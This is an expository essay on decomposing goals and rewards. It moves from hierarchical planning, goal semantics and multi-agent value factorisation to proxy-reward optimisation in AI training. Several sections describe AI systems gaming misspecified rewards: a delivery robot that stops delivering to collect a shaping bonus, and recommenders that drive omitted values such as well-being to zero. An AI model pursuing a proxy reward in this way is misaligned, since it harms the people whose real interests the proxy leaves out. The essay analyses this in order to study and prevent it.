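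Finding the right values is the hard part, since they depend on the solution to the next subtask. In 1995, Dean and Lin proposed a method that starts with guessed values, solves all the subtasks, computes what each exit was actually worth, and repeats. This is similar to the exchange of prices between the centre and the sectors in Kornai and Lipták's work. Dean and Lin's method eventually reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but Dietterich points out that solving the subtasks repeatedly isn't always faster than solving the undivided problem once. He concludes that in practice the programmer has to supply the values.

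In his experiments, Dietterich used a simpler rule. Ending a subtask in an acceptable place scored 0, and ending it anywhere else scored a fixed penalty, such as −100. He reports that this worked very well on the problems he tested, but that mistakes were easy to make. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer defines the second subtask as finished when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the right-hand room. From most places in that room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the left-hand room. The first subtask then sends it out again, and this can repeat for ever, with each subtask succeeding every time by its own definition. The programmer can fix the error by counting only the goal as success, but Dietterich warns that such errors can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

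A designer might settle for recursive optimality because a routine that leaves a room without considering the destination can be reused for every destination. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) makes the same comparison with two exits and describes a compromise available in MAXQ. The designer can include the destination in the exit subtask's information, but only where it matters. The program then has to learn more, since the best door may differ for each destination, but subtasks elsewhere remain reusable.

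### What counts as a goal

In the block and door examples, each separate goal is worth achieving. A planner can also go wrong by splitting a good goal into parts that aren't good in themselves.

Traditional planners treat a goal as a condition that is either met or not. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, ask what this implies about a person's preferences. It can't mean that every outcome in which the goal holds is better than every outcome in which it doesn't. A hungry monkey wants bananas, but it may get them after a very long wait, or slip on a peel, and some outcomes without bananas are better than that. Wellman and Doyle therefore define a goal as something preferred *with all else equal*. If r stands for everything else that matters, G is a goal when

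(G, r) is at least as good as (not G, r)

for every r for which both outcomes are possible. This is close to separability for a part with two options, with the added requirement that G is never the worse one.

Their main example has three facts: whether a person is wearing a raincoat, whether they are out in the rain, and whether their dog has fleas. All else equal, the person would rather be out of the rain and would rather have a dog without fleas. They prefer to wear the raincoat when they are out in the rain and not to wear it otherwise. Being out of the rain and having a dog without fleas are therefore goals, but neither wearing the raincoat nor going without it is a goal.

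Now describe the same outcomes differently, using these four facts:

- The person is wearing a raincoat.
- The dog has no fleas.
- The person is out of the rain and wearing a raincoat.
- The person is out of the rain and not wearing a raincoat.

These facts still distinguish every outcome. If the person is in the rain, the last two are false with or without the coat, so the coat can change while the rest of the list stays the same. If the person is out of the rain, taking off the coat also changes the last two facts, so all else is no longer equal and the definition excludes this comparison. The only comparisons left are in the rain, where wearing the coat is always preferred, so wearing it becomes a goal.

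A different description can also make going without the coat a goal. If the last two facts are about being in the rain instead of out of it, only the comparisons in dry conditions remain. Wellman and Doyle prove a general version of this result. If neither a condition nor its opposite is strictly a goal under some description, then either the person never cares about the condition, or some other description makes it a goal and yet another makes its opposite a goal.

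This weakens any argument that starts from a list of goals that look separable. Adding "a good match" to the list made the dinner's value additive, but it also introduced facts that couldn't vary freely. Wellman and Doyle's results limit the problem. If every combination of the listed facts is possible, anything that is a goal under that description is a goal under all the others. The raincoat example doesn't meet this condition, because nobody can wear a coat out of the rain without wearing a coat.

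They also suggest three ways to replace a goal that holds only in some conditions. The first is to build the condition into the goal, as in "either stay out of the rain or wear a coat". The second is to find a more basic goal, such as being dry. The third is to apply the goal only to the outcomes where it holds, and ask for a coat only when it rains. An assistant told to "make sure she wears a coat" will sometimes get it wrong, while one told to "keep her dry" can decide about the coat after seeing the weather.

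Splitting a joint goal can go wrong for a similar reason. Planners routinely replace "X and Y" with the two goals X and Y. Wellman and Doyle show that this step isn't generally valid, because a combination can be desirable when its members aren't. Suppose a patient needs an operation under anaesthetic:

| | Anaesthetic | No anaesthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 10 | −20 |
| No operation | −1 | 0 |

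The best outcome is to have both the operation and the anaesthetic. But the anaesthetic without the operation is worse than nothing, and the operation without the anaesthetic is much worse, so neither is a goal by the definition above. If separate teams pursue them and one can succeed without the other, the patient may end up worse off than if both teams had failed. The mistake can go unnoticed until one team fails, because it does no harm while both succeed.

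Like the couple's separate rankings of flights and hotels, a list of goals doesn't settle which one to give up when the planner can't achieve them all, even if every goal is sound. Planners therefore often attach numbers to their goals.

Wellman and Doyle (1992), in *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning*, argue that anyone who writes a separate utility function for one feature of an outcome is in effect claiming that the feature is *utility independent*: preferences between gambles on that feature stay the same whatever levels the other features are fixed at. This is a stronger condition than separability.

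Wellman and Doyle illustrate this with a military transport operation. One function covers money and delay, and another covers money, vehicles, facilities and crews. Both groups include money, so Gorman's theorem, which Li and colleagues applied to rows and columns, implies that money and delay are each independent. Suppose that planners with plenty of money prefer a certain one-day delay to an even chance of no delay or a two-day delay, but prefer the gamble when money is short. Delay is then not utility independent of money, so the two functions can't both be right. The people who wrote them may not have noticed that the functions jointly implied this independence. Wellman and Doyle still allow that separate functions may be worth using without full independence, when the computing effort saved outweighs the harm from errors.

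### Goals that change each other's value

Many planners don't have the resources to achieve all their goals, so they have to choose which to pursue. A Mars rover with a limited battery is a standard example. Researchers call this *partial satisfaction planning* and usually look for the plan with the highest *net benefit*, the value of the goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions. *Planning with Goal Utility Dependencies* (Do, Benton and colleagues, 2007) observes that earlier work had assumed the goals were independent, so that their values added up.

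The assumption can fail in two directions. Suppose two boots are worth 100 as a pair but nothing separately, and each costs 30. A planner that considers one boot at a time buys neither, because each would cost 30 and bring no benefit. It therefore loses the net gain of 100 − 60 = 40 from buying the pair.

Suppose two photographs of the same rock are worth 50 each alone but only 55 together, and each costs 20 to take. A planner that evaluates them separately calculates a net benefit of 50 − 20 = 30 for each, so it takes both and gets 55 − 40 = 15. Taking only one would have brought 30, so evaluating them separately loses 15.

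Giving each item a better score doesn't fully solve either problem. If each boot scores 50, the planner buys both, but it also buys a single boot when the shop has only one in stock, and loses 30. If the two photographs get the same score, the planner takes both or neither, unless it breaks the tie by looking at the pair.

Benton (2012), in *Partial Satisfaction Planning*, separates such *utility dependencies* from *cost dependencies*, where goals share actions or interfere with each other. A rover might earn 30 for each of two soil samples at a distant site, where the only cost is a drive of 40. The values of the two samples add up, but a planner that counts the whole drive against each sample will skip both and miss a net gain of 20. Sussman's blocks show the other kind of cost dependency, where the goals interfere.

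Achieving related goals may also raise a goal's utility in one problem and lower it in another, as Estlin and Gaines point out in *An Optimization Framework for Interdependent Planning Goals*. A second photograph of a rock might be nearly worthless as a record but essential for measuring the rock's shape. A designer therefore can't always build fixed interactions into the planner.

Do and colleagues represent the dependencies with generalised additive utility. If S is the set of goals that a plan achieves and G₁ to Gₖ are the groups of goals, then

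U(S) = f₁(S ∩ G₁) + … + fₖ(S ∩ Gₖ) − the cost of the actions.

Each f is a table with a value for every combination of goals in its group. The boots form one group and the photographs another.

They built two planners. The first, iPUD, translates the whole problem into an integer programme, a set of equations and inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers. The second, SPUDS, searches forward from the starting situation and uses estimates to decide which states to explore. As Benton explains, SPUDS first makes a simplified plan that ignores how actions obstruct each other and how goals affect each other's value. It then uses a small integer programme to choose the best set of goals within that plan, counting shared costs and all the utility dependencies. iPUD therefore coordinates goals throughout planning, while SPUDS does so mainly when it selects them.

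Do and colleagues compared the planners on several benchmark domains. They found that iPUD handled utility dependencies more readily and could guarantee the best plan within a bounded number of time steps, though a longer plan might still have a higher net benefit. SPUDS scaled much better to larger problems.

Russell and Holden (2010), in *Handling Goal Utility Dependencies in a Satisfiability Framework*, tried a third approach, a planner called MSATPLAN. It turns the problem into a long list of logical conditions. Some are hard and have to hold, such as the rule that an action needs its preconditions. Others are soft, and breaking one adds a penalty. Each action carries a penalty equal to its cost, and each group of goals carries a penalty equal to the value missed compared with the group's best combination. A general-purpose solver then looks for the lowest total. For the boots and photographs,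 the totals are:

| Achieved | Boots | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 + 0 = 100 | 55 + 0 = 55 |
| One | 100 + 30 = 130 | 5 + 20 = 25 |
| Both | 0 + 60 = 60 | 0 + 40 = 40 |

In each sum, the first number is the value missed and the second is the cost. The lowest totals are 60 and 25, so the planner buys both boots and takes one photograph.

Russell and Holden tested MSATPLAN on six domains from past planning competitions: DriverLog, Depot, ZenoTravel, Rovers, Truck and Pathways. They didn't have the commercial solver that iPUD uses, so they rebuilt iPUD's approach with an open-source solver. They made ten versions of each problem, allowing from one to ten time steps, and gave each planner half an hour per version. MSATPLAN solved 233 per cent more versions than the rebuilt iPUD in Depot and 107 per cent more in Truck. The rebuilt iPUD solved 27 per cent more in DriverLog, 40 per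 cent more in ZenoTravel and 2 per cent more in Rovers. Russell and Holden couldn't compare the two on Pathways because the rebuilt iPUD needs a translation step, which almost always failed to finish in time.

These figures show that planners can handle interacting goals on moderately sized problems, but they don't measure how much a planner loses by ignoring the interactions, because both programs account for them. Russell and Holden also generated the action costs and utilities at random. Achieving a goal added between 100 and 200 to the utility, depending on certain other goals, so no goal was worthless on its own, the way a single boot is.

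Benton addresses loss more directly. He reports that estimates that include utility dependencies performed much better than an earlier planner's method, which ignored them when dropping goals. This comparison requires problems that contain dependencies, so it is evidence that ignoring a known interaction loses value, but it doesn't show how often the goals of a real rover or company interact this strongly.

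### Joining plans under several objectives

The planners above combine everything into one number, net benefit. Sometimes the person in charge hasn't decided how much of one objective to give up for another, such as money for reliability. Separate planners can then return a set of plans instead of a single one. The useful plans are those that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another, and together they form the *Pareto front*.

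Suppose water flows through two pumps in turn, so the system works only if both do. For pump one, light maintenance costs 1 and keeps it working 80 per cent of the time, and heavy maintenance costs 3 and keeps it working 95 per cent of the time. For pump two, light maintenance costs 1 for 50 per cent and heavy maintenance costs 2 for 90 per cent. If the pumps fail independently, the combinations are:

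| Pump one | Pump two | Total cost | System works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Light | 2 | 40% |
| Light | Heavy | 3 | 72% |
| Heavy | Light | 4 | 47.5% |
| Heavy | Heavy | 5 | 85.5% |

Both options for each pump are on that pump's front. But heavy maintenance for pump one with light maintenance for pump two is more expensive and less reliable than the reverse, so someone has to compare the combinations. The separate planners can still safely discard bad options. If pump one had a third option that cost 4 and kept it working 90 per cent of the time, heavy maintenance would be cheaper and more reliable, so replacing the third option with it would improve any system. The same argument supports the basic safe case, where each part has one number instead of two.

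In *New Modelling and Solution Frameworks for Multiple Objectives, Decomposability and Impulsivity*, Fairley, Shone and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for Markov decision processes, models in which a controller repeatedly chooses actions while the state changes partly by chance, as when machines wear out. Their large process consists of smaller ones that share objectives, which may be non-linear, like the product of the two pumps' reliabilities. They show that, under added restrictions on the solutions, finding an approximate Pareto front for the whole is equivalent to finding the front of each smaller process and joining the results. They use Dantzig and Wolfe's decomposition to find the separate fronts and a further optimisation with yes-or-no choices to join them, and apply the method to a maintenance problem.

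Fairley and colleagues restrict themselves to policies under which the large process splits into smaller ones that run independently, and this restriction can exclude useful plans. Suppose there are two pumps and either one is enough. Repairing the first becomes much more urgent if the second has just failed, but a policy that keeps the pumps independent can't respond to that. The separate menus wouldn't contain a plan that does, so no method of combining them could recover it.

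Sussman's blocks and the two rooms fail the same condition, because what one planner does changes the situation in which the next has to act. A menu would help only if each entry included the resulting situation. The robot's menu for the first room would list "near door, 3 steps" and "far door, 5 steps", and the planner for the second room could then add 12 steps from the near door or 4 from the far door. The blocks menu would have to list the two-move route to "B on C" as well as the one-move route, although the extra move is unnecessary for that goal alone. The menus grow with the number of situations, and eventually preparing them takes as much work as planning everything together.

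## What happens when an AI is trained on separate objectives

Someone who trains an AI system faces the planner's problem with less information. The trainer can't list the situations that each part leads to. The trainer has only a few scores, perhaps one for helpful answers and one for honest ones, and a procedure that keeps adjusting the system to raise some total of these scores. The total may rank the system's early answers accurately but its later ones inaccurately, because training moves the system towards answers that nobody considered when choosing the scores. A decomposition that was good enough at first may then lose a lot of value as the optimisation gets stronger.

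### A small error in a reward

Suppose the true value of an assistant is its helpfulness multiplied by its honesty. Suppose also that the two always sum to 10, because confident claims that go beyond the evidence make answers more helpful and less honest. The designers don't know the formula for true value, and they reward honesty plus 1.1 times helpfulness.

| Helpfulness | Honesty | Reward | True value |
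|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 10.2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10.5 | 25 |
| 6 | 4 | 10.6 | 24 |
| 8 | 2 | 10.8 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

Moving from 5 and 5 to 6 and 4 lowers the true value by only 1, but full optimisation lowers it from 25 to 0. In general, moving x points away from the middle lowers the true value by x², while each point of helpfulness adds the same 0.1 to the reward. Each step away from the middle therefore loses more value than the one before. If training starts at 2 and 8, the first three steps raise the true value from 16 to 25.

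Correcting the weight of 1.1 wouldn't solve the problem. With equal weights, every row would have a reward of 10, so training could end anywhere. With a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness, it would end at 0 and 10. No weights make a plain sum highest only in the middle, but a sum of logarithms is highest there. With the same faulty weight of 1.1, the sum of logarithms would lead to about 5.24 and 4.76, which is worth 24.94, so the error would reduce the value by 0.06 instead of 25.

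The loss also depends on the shared constraint. True value rises with each score, as in the basic safe case, so if helpfulness and honesty could each reach 10 independently, any positive weights would lead to the best outcome. A floor also limits the loss. If honesty can't fall below 3, full optimisation ends with helpfulness at 7 and honesty at 3, which is worth 21.

A small error in a reward can also do great harm when it is repeated. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward that gives a little credit for a step towards the real goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot earns 100 for each parcel it delivers and needs 50 moves to fetch and deliver each one, an average of 2 per move. Its designers add a reward of 5 for every move it spends holding a parcel. A robot that keeps delivering, and carries a parcel for 10 of every 50 moves, now averages 2 + 1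 = 3 per move, while one that stands still with a parcel earns 5. A robot that maximises its reward will therefore stop delivering, even though the added reward is only a twentieth of the real one.

### Rewards that leave something out

The reward for the assistant includes everything that matters and combines it wrongly. A reward can also omit things. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask how bad this can get. Their model has a robot that changes the world on a human's behalf, and it makes these assumptions:

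- The human cares about several attributes of the world, and U is continuous and rises with each of them.
- Resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them.
- Every attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The reward is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes, but it omits at least one attribute.
- The robot keeps changing the world until the reward is as high as it can get.

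The first proof shows that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's reward is at its lowest level there. Otherwise the robot could get a higher reward by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that is included.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. U is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system takes this path:

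| Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system helps at first, because revenue and engagement were too low, and then does harm. In the last step, the reward rises by 0.14 while the true value falls by 1.86. This loss comes from the omission combined with the shared constraint. Interactions between preferences play no part, because U is a plain sum.

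Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete reward eventually brings U down to a chosen level or below, however low that level is. The first is that, for every level, the set of feasible states at least as good as that level is *compact*, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. They also prove the converse, that without compactness the guarantee fails for some incomplete reward.

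Diminishing returns can produce compactness. An attribute's *sensitivity* is the change in U per unit of resources spent on it. Compactness holds if U and resource use are both sums, each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, and the resources needed to raise an attribute by one unit never fall close to zero. An additive U therefore doesn't protect against an incomplete reward.

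They propose two remedies. In the first, the robot holds every omitted attribute fixed, so that a suitable reward rises only when U does. In the second, the human revises the reward at regular intervals. The second remedy fails if the robot may destroy resources for a tiny gain in reward, because the human can then be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off immediately. If the robot wastes nothing, the human can reward the most sensitive attributes and change the reward before the order of sensitivities changes.

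Combining the remedies can lead to the best state. The human rewards the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others fixed. In the content example, the human could first reward only revenue and diversity. The robot moves them from 1 and 7 to 5 each, which raises U from 16 to 18. The human then does the same with engagement and well-being, and U reaches its maximum of 20. All four sensitivities are now equal, just as the value of one more hour was equal across the two projects that shared 100 hours.

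NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the paper, also published a meta-review that records doubts about how well the results apply to real systems. In practice, trainers rarely know that a reward will stay fixed forever, or how far an omitted attribute can fall.

### When does maximising a proxy do harm?

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. In his example, true value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, neither can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total value of 6.64. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness gives about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, for a total of 4.25. This is harmful if the world started with 3 of each, worth 6, but a slight improvement if it started with 2 of each, worth 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish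 them. The theorem predicts harm only when beauty can fall far enough, and here it can't fall below 0.

Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it excludes every U that has a lowest possible value. Squeezing the values in this example onto a scale from 0 to 1, without changing the order of outcomes, would make compactness fail, but the proxy would still lead to the same state.

Neth replaces it with two conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Fully optimising the proxy then misses the best state, because it reduces all the omitted features to their minimum. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves the world worse than it started. The world with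 3 of each feature meets Actual Balance, since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but the world with 2 of each doesn't.

Actual Balance is enough for harm, but harm can occur without it. The content system started with a total of 16. If only diversity or only well-being had fallen to 0, the other three attributes could each have been 5.77, for a total of 17.3, so losing either one alone needn't have made things worse. But the system reduced both to 0, and the total fell to 14.14.

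Neth also distinguishes two measures of loss. *Ideal proxy loss* compares the result with the best feasible state, so it is the same as the decomposition loss. *Actual proxy loss* compares the result with the starting point. If the trainer starts with 3 of each, the ideal loss is 2.4 and the actual loss is 1.75. If the trainer starts with 2 of each, the ideal loss is still 2.4 but the actual loss is −0.25, which is a gain. In either case, finding and maximising the true U would be worthwhile if doing so reduced utility by less than 2.4, although only the trainer who started with 3 of each would see the situation get worse.

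These theorems cover proxies that omit features. The reward for helpfulness and honesty instead fits Neth's description of a proxy that includes the right features but combines them in too simple a formula. Optimising it still drives one feature to its minimum, because the reward for another point of helpfulness never shrinks. The theorems also cover only where optimisation ends, so a trainer can't use them to work out how many steps are safe.

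Neth doubts that trainers could often use Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's combined remedy, because it requires them to measure every feature and its sensitivity, and someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. His more modest proposal is to maximise the best available proxy, watch whether things are getting better overall, and stop when they get worse. On the path in the content table, that would mean stopping near 20. This works only if someone notices the decline and people can switch the system off. He cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues that found a similar rise and fall when training against a simplified reward model, so the pattern also occurs outside invented worlds.

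### Private rewards for a team

Designers can also divide a task among several learning agents and give each its own reward. In *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert (2003) studies what conditions these private rewards must meet for the agents to raise U for the whole team. His condition, which he also worked on with Kagan Tumer, is that the rewards be *factored*, meaning that if the other agents' actions are fixed, a change in one agent's action raises its private reward if and only if the change raises U.

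This is weaker than separability, because an agent's best action may still depend on what the others do. One way to satisfy it is to give every agent U itself as its reward. But in a team of a thousand, one agent's effect on U is hard to detect among the effects of the other 999, so each agent learns slowly. The *difference reward*, which Wolpert calls the Wonderful Life utility, addresses this:

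reward for agent i = U(everyone's actions) − U(the same actions, with agent i's replaced by a fixed default).

The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so when agent i changes its action, its reward changes by exactly as much as U does. The subtraction also removes much of what the other agents contribute. If two rovers photograph the same rock, and either photograph is worth 50 alone but the two are worth 55 together, each rover gets 5. A rover that knows the other will photograph the rock therefore won't spend 20 on a second photograph.

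Wolpert reports that, in many experiments, private rewards designed in this way have produced values of U up to orders of magnitude higher than giving every agent U as its reward. He also points out that, with factored rewards, when no agent can improve its private reward by changing its own action, no single change can raise U, but a joint change still might. For example, two agents that had settled on steak with red wine would stay there, although fish with white is worth 1 more.

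### A separate score for each agent

Another approach trains the agents together and lets them act separately. During training, a central program learns to score how good their joint actions are and derives a score for each agent's own actions. Afterwards, each agent picks its highest-scoring action without consulting the others. In a method called VDN, the joint score must be the sum of the agents' scores, which is the additive case from the first section. In QMIX, the joint score may be any function of the agents' scores that never falls when one of them rises, which is the basic safe case from that section.

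*QMIX* (2018) acknowledges that, under this rule, QMIX can't exactly represent a task in which one agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. VDN is more restricted: *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that VDN can't represent even a simple table that QMIX can.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, test both methods on a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C and share the payoff:

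| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B | Second agent: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| First agent: B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| First agent: C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best choice is for both to pick A. They trained the agents for 20,000 steps with random actions, so that every pair came up often, and compared VDN and QMIX with their own method, QTRAN. The agents learned these scores for A, B and C:

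| Method | First agent's scores | Second agent's scores | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | −2.29, −1.22, −0.73 | −3.14, −2.29, −2.41 | C and B | 0 |
| QMIX | −1.02, 0.11, 0.10 | −0.92, 0.00, 0.01 | B and C | 0 |
| QTRAN | 3.84, −2.06, −2.25 | 4.16, 2.29, 2.29 | A and A | 8 |

If an agent's partner chooses at random, A looks like a bad choice, with an average payoff of −5.33 against −4 for B or C. VDN's scores reflect these averages. QMIX can combine the agents' scores nonlinearly, but it still has to rank A and B the same way whatever the partner does. In the actual game, A is 20 better than B if the partner picks A and 12 worse if the partner picks B.

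*Weighted QMIX* (2020) attributes failures of this kind to the rule itself, not to a lack of computing power or exploration, and uses a payoff table from Son and colleagues as its example. For the nine payoffs above, however, the function with the lowest total squared error under the rule would choose correctly, and QMIX missed it in training. The best rising function that ranks A last gives every pair containing A a score of −8, close to what QMIX learned, and has an error of 320. A function that gives 8 to the pair A and A and −6 to every other pair also obeys the rule, and its error is only 288. But if we add a fourth action with the same payoffs as B and C, the lowest errors for these two kinds of function become 343 and 518, so even the closest fit chooses wrongly. *ConcaveQ* (2023) argues that methods with this rule may capture an arbitrarily small share of the best joint actions as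 the number of agents or actions grows.

QTRAN succeeds because its scores don't have to reproduce every payoff. In a game like this one, where the agents see everything relevant, the scores must add up to the true payoff for the pair that the agents choose, and to at least the true payoff for every other pair. The chosen pair has the highest sum, and that sum is its true payoff, so no other pair can have a higher payoff. For A and B, QTRAN's scores add up to 6.13 although the payoff is −12, but this error doesn't affect the choice.

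Such scores exist for any single table, since one can give each agent 1 for its action in the best pair and 0 for every other action. The hard part is finding the best pair, which QTRAN does by learning a separate estimate of the joint payoffs. Its scores are also a poor guide when a partner makes a mistake. The first agent's score for A is 5.9 higher than its score for B whatever the second agent does, so if the second picks B by accident, the first still picks A and the team gets −12 instead of 0.

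Son and colleagues also tested the three methods on a hunting game. The team earned a reward of 1 when at least two predators caught a prey together and paid a penalty of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 when one caught it alone. With the lowest penalty, predators trained with any of the methods learned to hunt. With four predators and a higher penalty, those trained with VDN or QMIX learned to run away from the prey. QTRAN isn't bound by QMIX's rule, but one version of it still never achieved a positive reward in the hardest setting, while a second version kept improving up to ten million training steps.

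The results also depend on how the agents explore. In a resource-sharing task with ten agents, all three methods found the best policy when the agents gradually shifted from random actions to the ones with the highest scores. VDN and QMIX did much worse when the agents acted randomly throughout. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) removes QMIX's rule but keeps the rest of its design. It hypothesises that agents which mostly choose their highest-scoring actions will learn scores that fit together even if the design doesn't require it. Without the rule, though, the agents' separate choices are not guaranteed to match the best joint action.

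These failures differ from the one with helpfulness and honesty, where more optimisation made a nearly correct answer worse. In the game, the wrong actions already have the highest scores, so the more strictly each agent follows the scores, the more likely the team is to get 0 instead of 8.

### Training a language model for several values

Language models pose a further difficulty because training for every value changes the same parameters, the numbers that determine the model's answers. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*. They train LLaMA2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, on pairs of answers so that it becomes more likely to give the preferred one. Training on each value separately produces a *value vector*, which records how the parameters changed. One can then add several vectors to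 the original model, each with its own weight.

When Xu and colleagues combined ordinary value vectors, improving one value often made another worse. They attribute this to dependence between the vectors. In a step they call decorrelation, they train the vectors one after another and penalise each one for statistical dependence on the earlier ones. They also change how the vectors are weighted. Earlier methods usually require the weights to sum to 1, so the vectors for two equally important values are each applied at half strength. Xu and colleagues let each weight vary separately between 0 and 1, and use a validation set to keep the combinations that no other combination beats on every value.

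They tested the method on about 160,000 dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness and on another 10,000 pairs of answers rated for helpfulness and safety, setting aside 5 per cent of the prompts for the final test. Small reward models scored the answers. On the first dataset, removing one or both changes gave these results:

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
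| Value training with neither change | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Freer weights only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Decorrelation only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both changes | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Decorrelation alone adds 1.70 to helpfulness compared with the version that has neither change, while freer weights alone add 0.80. These gains aren't additive either, since the two changes together add 1.80 rather than 2.50.

Xu and colleagues report that, on both datasets, their method offered better combinations of the two values than all the alternatives they tried, including training on a weighted sum of the objectives, training on one value after another, and averaging separately trained models. GPT-4, used as a judge, also picked their model's answers in most comparisons. The result didn't depend much on the strength of the penalty, and each decorrelated vector worked about as well alone as an ordinary one. This is good evidence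 that interference was reducing this model's performance, but weaker evidence about larger models, which have more parameters to keep the values apart. The judges were also models, and they make errors of their own.

### Interference is not interaction

*Interference in training* means that changing the parameters to improve one score makes another worse. It results from the model and the training method. Preference interaction would remain even if the trainers could set each quality of an answer independently, because it comes from what people want.

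Either can occur without the other. Suppose U is the plain sum of politeness and accuracy, but training for politeness makes a small model forget facts. There is interference and no interaction, and a better training method could remove the loss entirely. Now suppose an assistant can give detailed or vague medical instructions, and the content can be right or wrong:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
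| Detailed | 10 | −5 |
| Vague | 6 | −1 |

Detail is good when the content is right and bad when it is wrong. With perfectly independent value vectors, a trainer could adjust detail without affecting accuracy, but could not use a fixed score for detail to decide which way to adjust it. The assistant needs to give more detail when it is more likely to be right.

Xu and colleagues measure success by averaging each value separately, which can't reveal an interaction of this kind. In the earlier example, the assistant's true value is helpfulness times honesty. Suppose two versions of that assistant each answer two questions. The first scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for honesty on one question, and 0 and 10 on the other. The second scores 5 for each on both questions. Both versions average 5 for helpfulness and 5 for honesty, but every answer from the first is worth 0 and every answer from the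 second is worth 25. The value depends on which qualities occur together, as with the traveller's ticket and visa. To measure this, a trainer has to score each complete answer before averaging.

Decorrelation could even remove something useful. If people want detail only in accurate answers, detail and accuracy should depend on each other in the model's behaviour. Independent parameter changes don't rule that out, because the same change can affect different answers differently, but the penalty doesn't encourage it.

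### When separate scores do better

In some experiments, separate scores also beat a single one, most clearly with Wolpert's private rewards. Giving every agent U captures the whole preference exactly, but each agent learns more easily from a reward that isolates its own contribution. This difference reward is still faithful to the whole preference, because it ranks each agent's own actions as U does.

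Xu and colleagues found a similar result for language models, where their separately trained vectors did better than training on a weighted sum of the objectives. This doesn't show that human values are separable, because both methods use the same separate preference data and differ in whether they combine the values during training or afterwards. Combining them afterwards also lets a trainer try many weights without training a new model for each.

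Trainers can also score an answer against a list of separate criteria. Xu and colleagues cite several methods that train one reward model per value and add up the results, including *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, a 2023 paper by Zeqiu Wu and others. A grader who gives a long answer about a medicine a single overall mark may not notice that it lacks a warning, but has to look for one if asked about warnings separately. Separate scores also let the trainer see what was wrong with a bad answer.

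The risk comes from how the trainer combines the scores for separate objectives. Suppose an answer to a medical question earns 4 points for the correct dose, 3 for a warning about side effects and 3 for clear language. A clear answer with a warning and the wrong dose gets 6 points, while a clumsily worded answer that gives only the correct dose gets 4. A system that often can't work out the dose will learn to earn the other 6 points. To prevent this, the trainer can still score the three criteria separately but give 0 to any answer with the wrong dose.

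Stronger optimisation may also fix this problem. If the criteria don't compete, a system that learns to work out doses will meet all three and get 10 points under either rule. But if a strict word limit leaves room for only two of them, the sum gives 7 points to a dose with a warning, 7 to a dose in clear language, and 6 to an answer without a dose. The two best answers tie because a warning and clear language are worth 3 points each, so it matters whether those numbers are right. It hardly mattered when the system could meet both criteria.

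## How to check whether a decomposition is safe

People can often find a harmful interaction before they act, provided that they can judge some complete outcomes. Suppose three partners own a café that sells cakes during the day and has no music. Each takes charge of one decision: the menu, the opening hours or live music. They share this whole preference:

| | Day, no music | Day, music | Evening, no music | Evening, music |
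|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hot meals | 5 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The present café is worth 6. Each partner looks for an improvement, assuming the other two will change nothing. Hot meals alone would lower the value to 5, evening hours alone to 3 and live music alone to 5, so no partner makes a change. But all three changes together would raise the value to 10, so deciding separately loses 4.

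### Five checks

The partners could have found this loss by working through five steps:

1. List everything that each part affects.
2. Look for limits that the parts share.
3. Rank each part's options several times, with the other parts fixed in different ways.
4. Measure how strongly pairs of parts interact.
5. Compare the assembled choice with other complete outcomes.

Later steps can't correct for something left out of the first. For example, cooking smells may reach the flats upstairs, and staff may have trouble getting home after an evening shift. If the partners forget these effects when they judge the outcomes, the numbers in the table will be wrong, and every check that uses them will carry the same error. The parents who forgot about sleep when they chose cola would have found no interaction between lunch and the afternoon.

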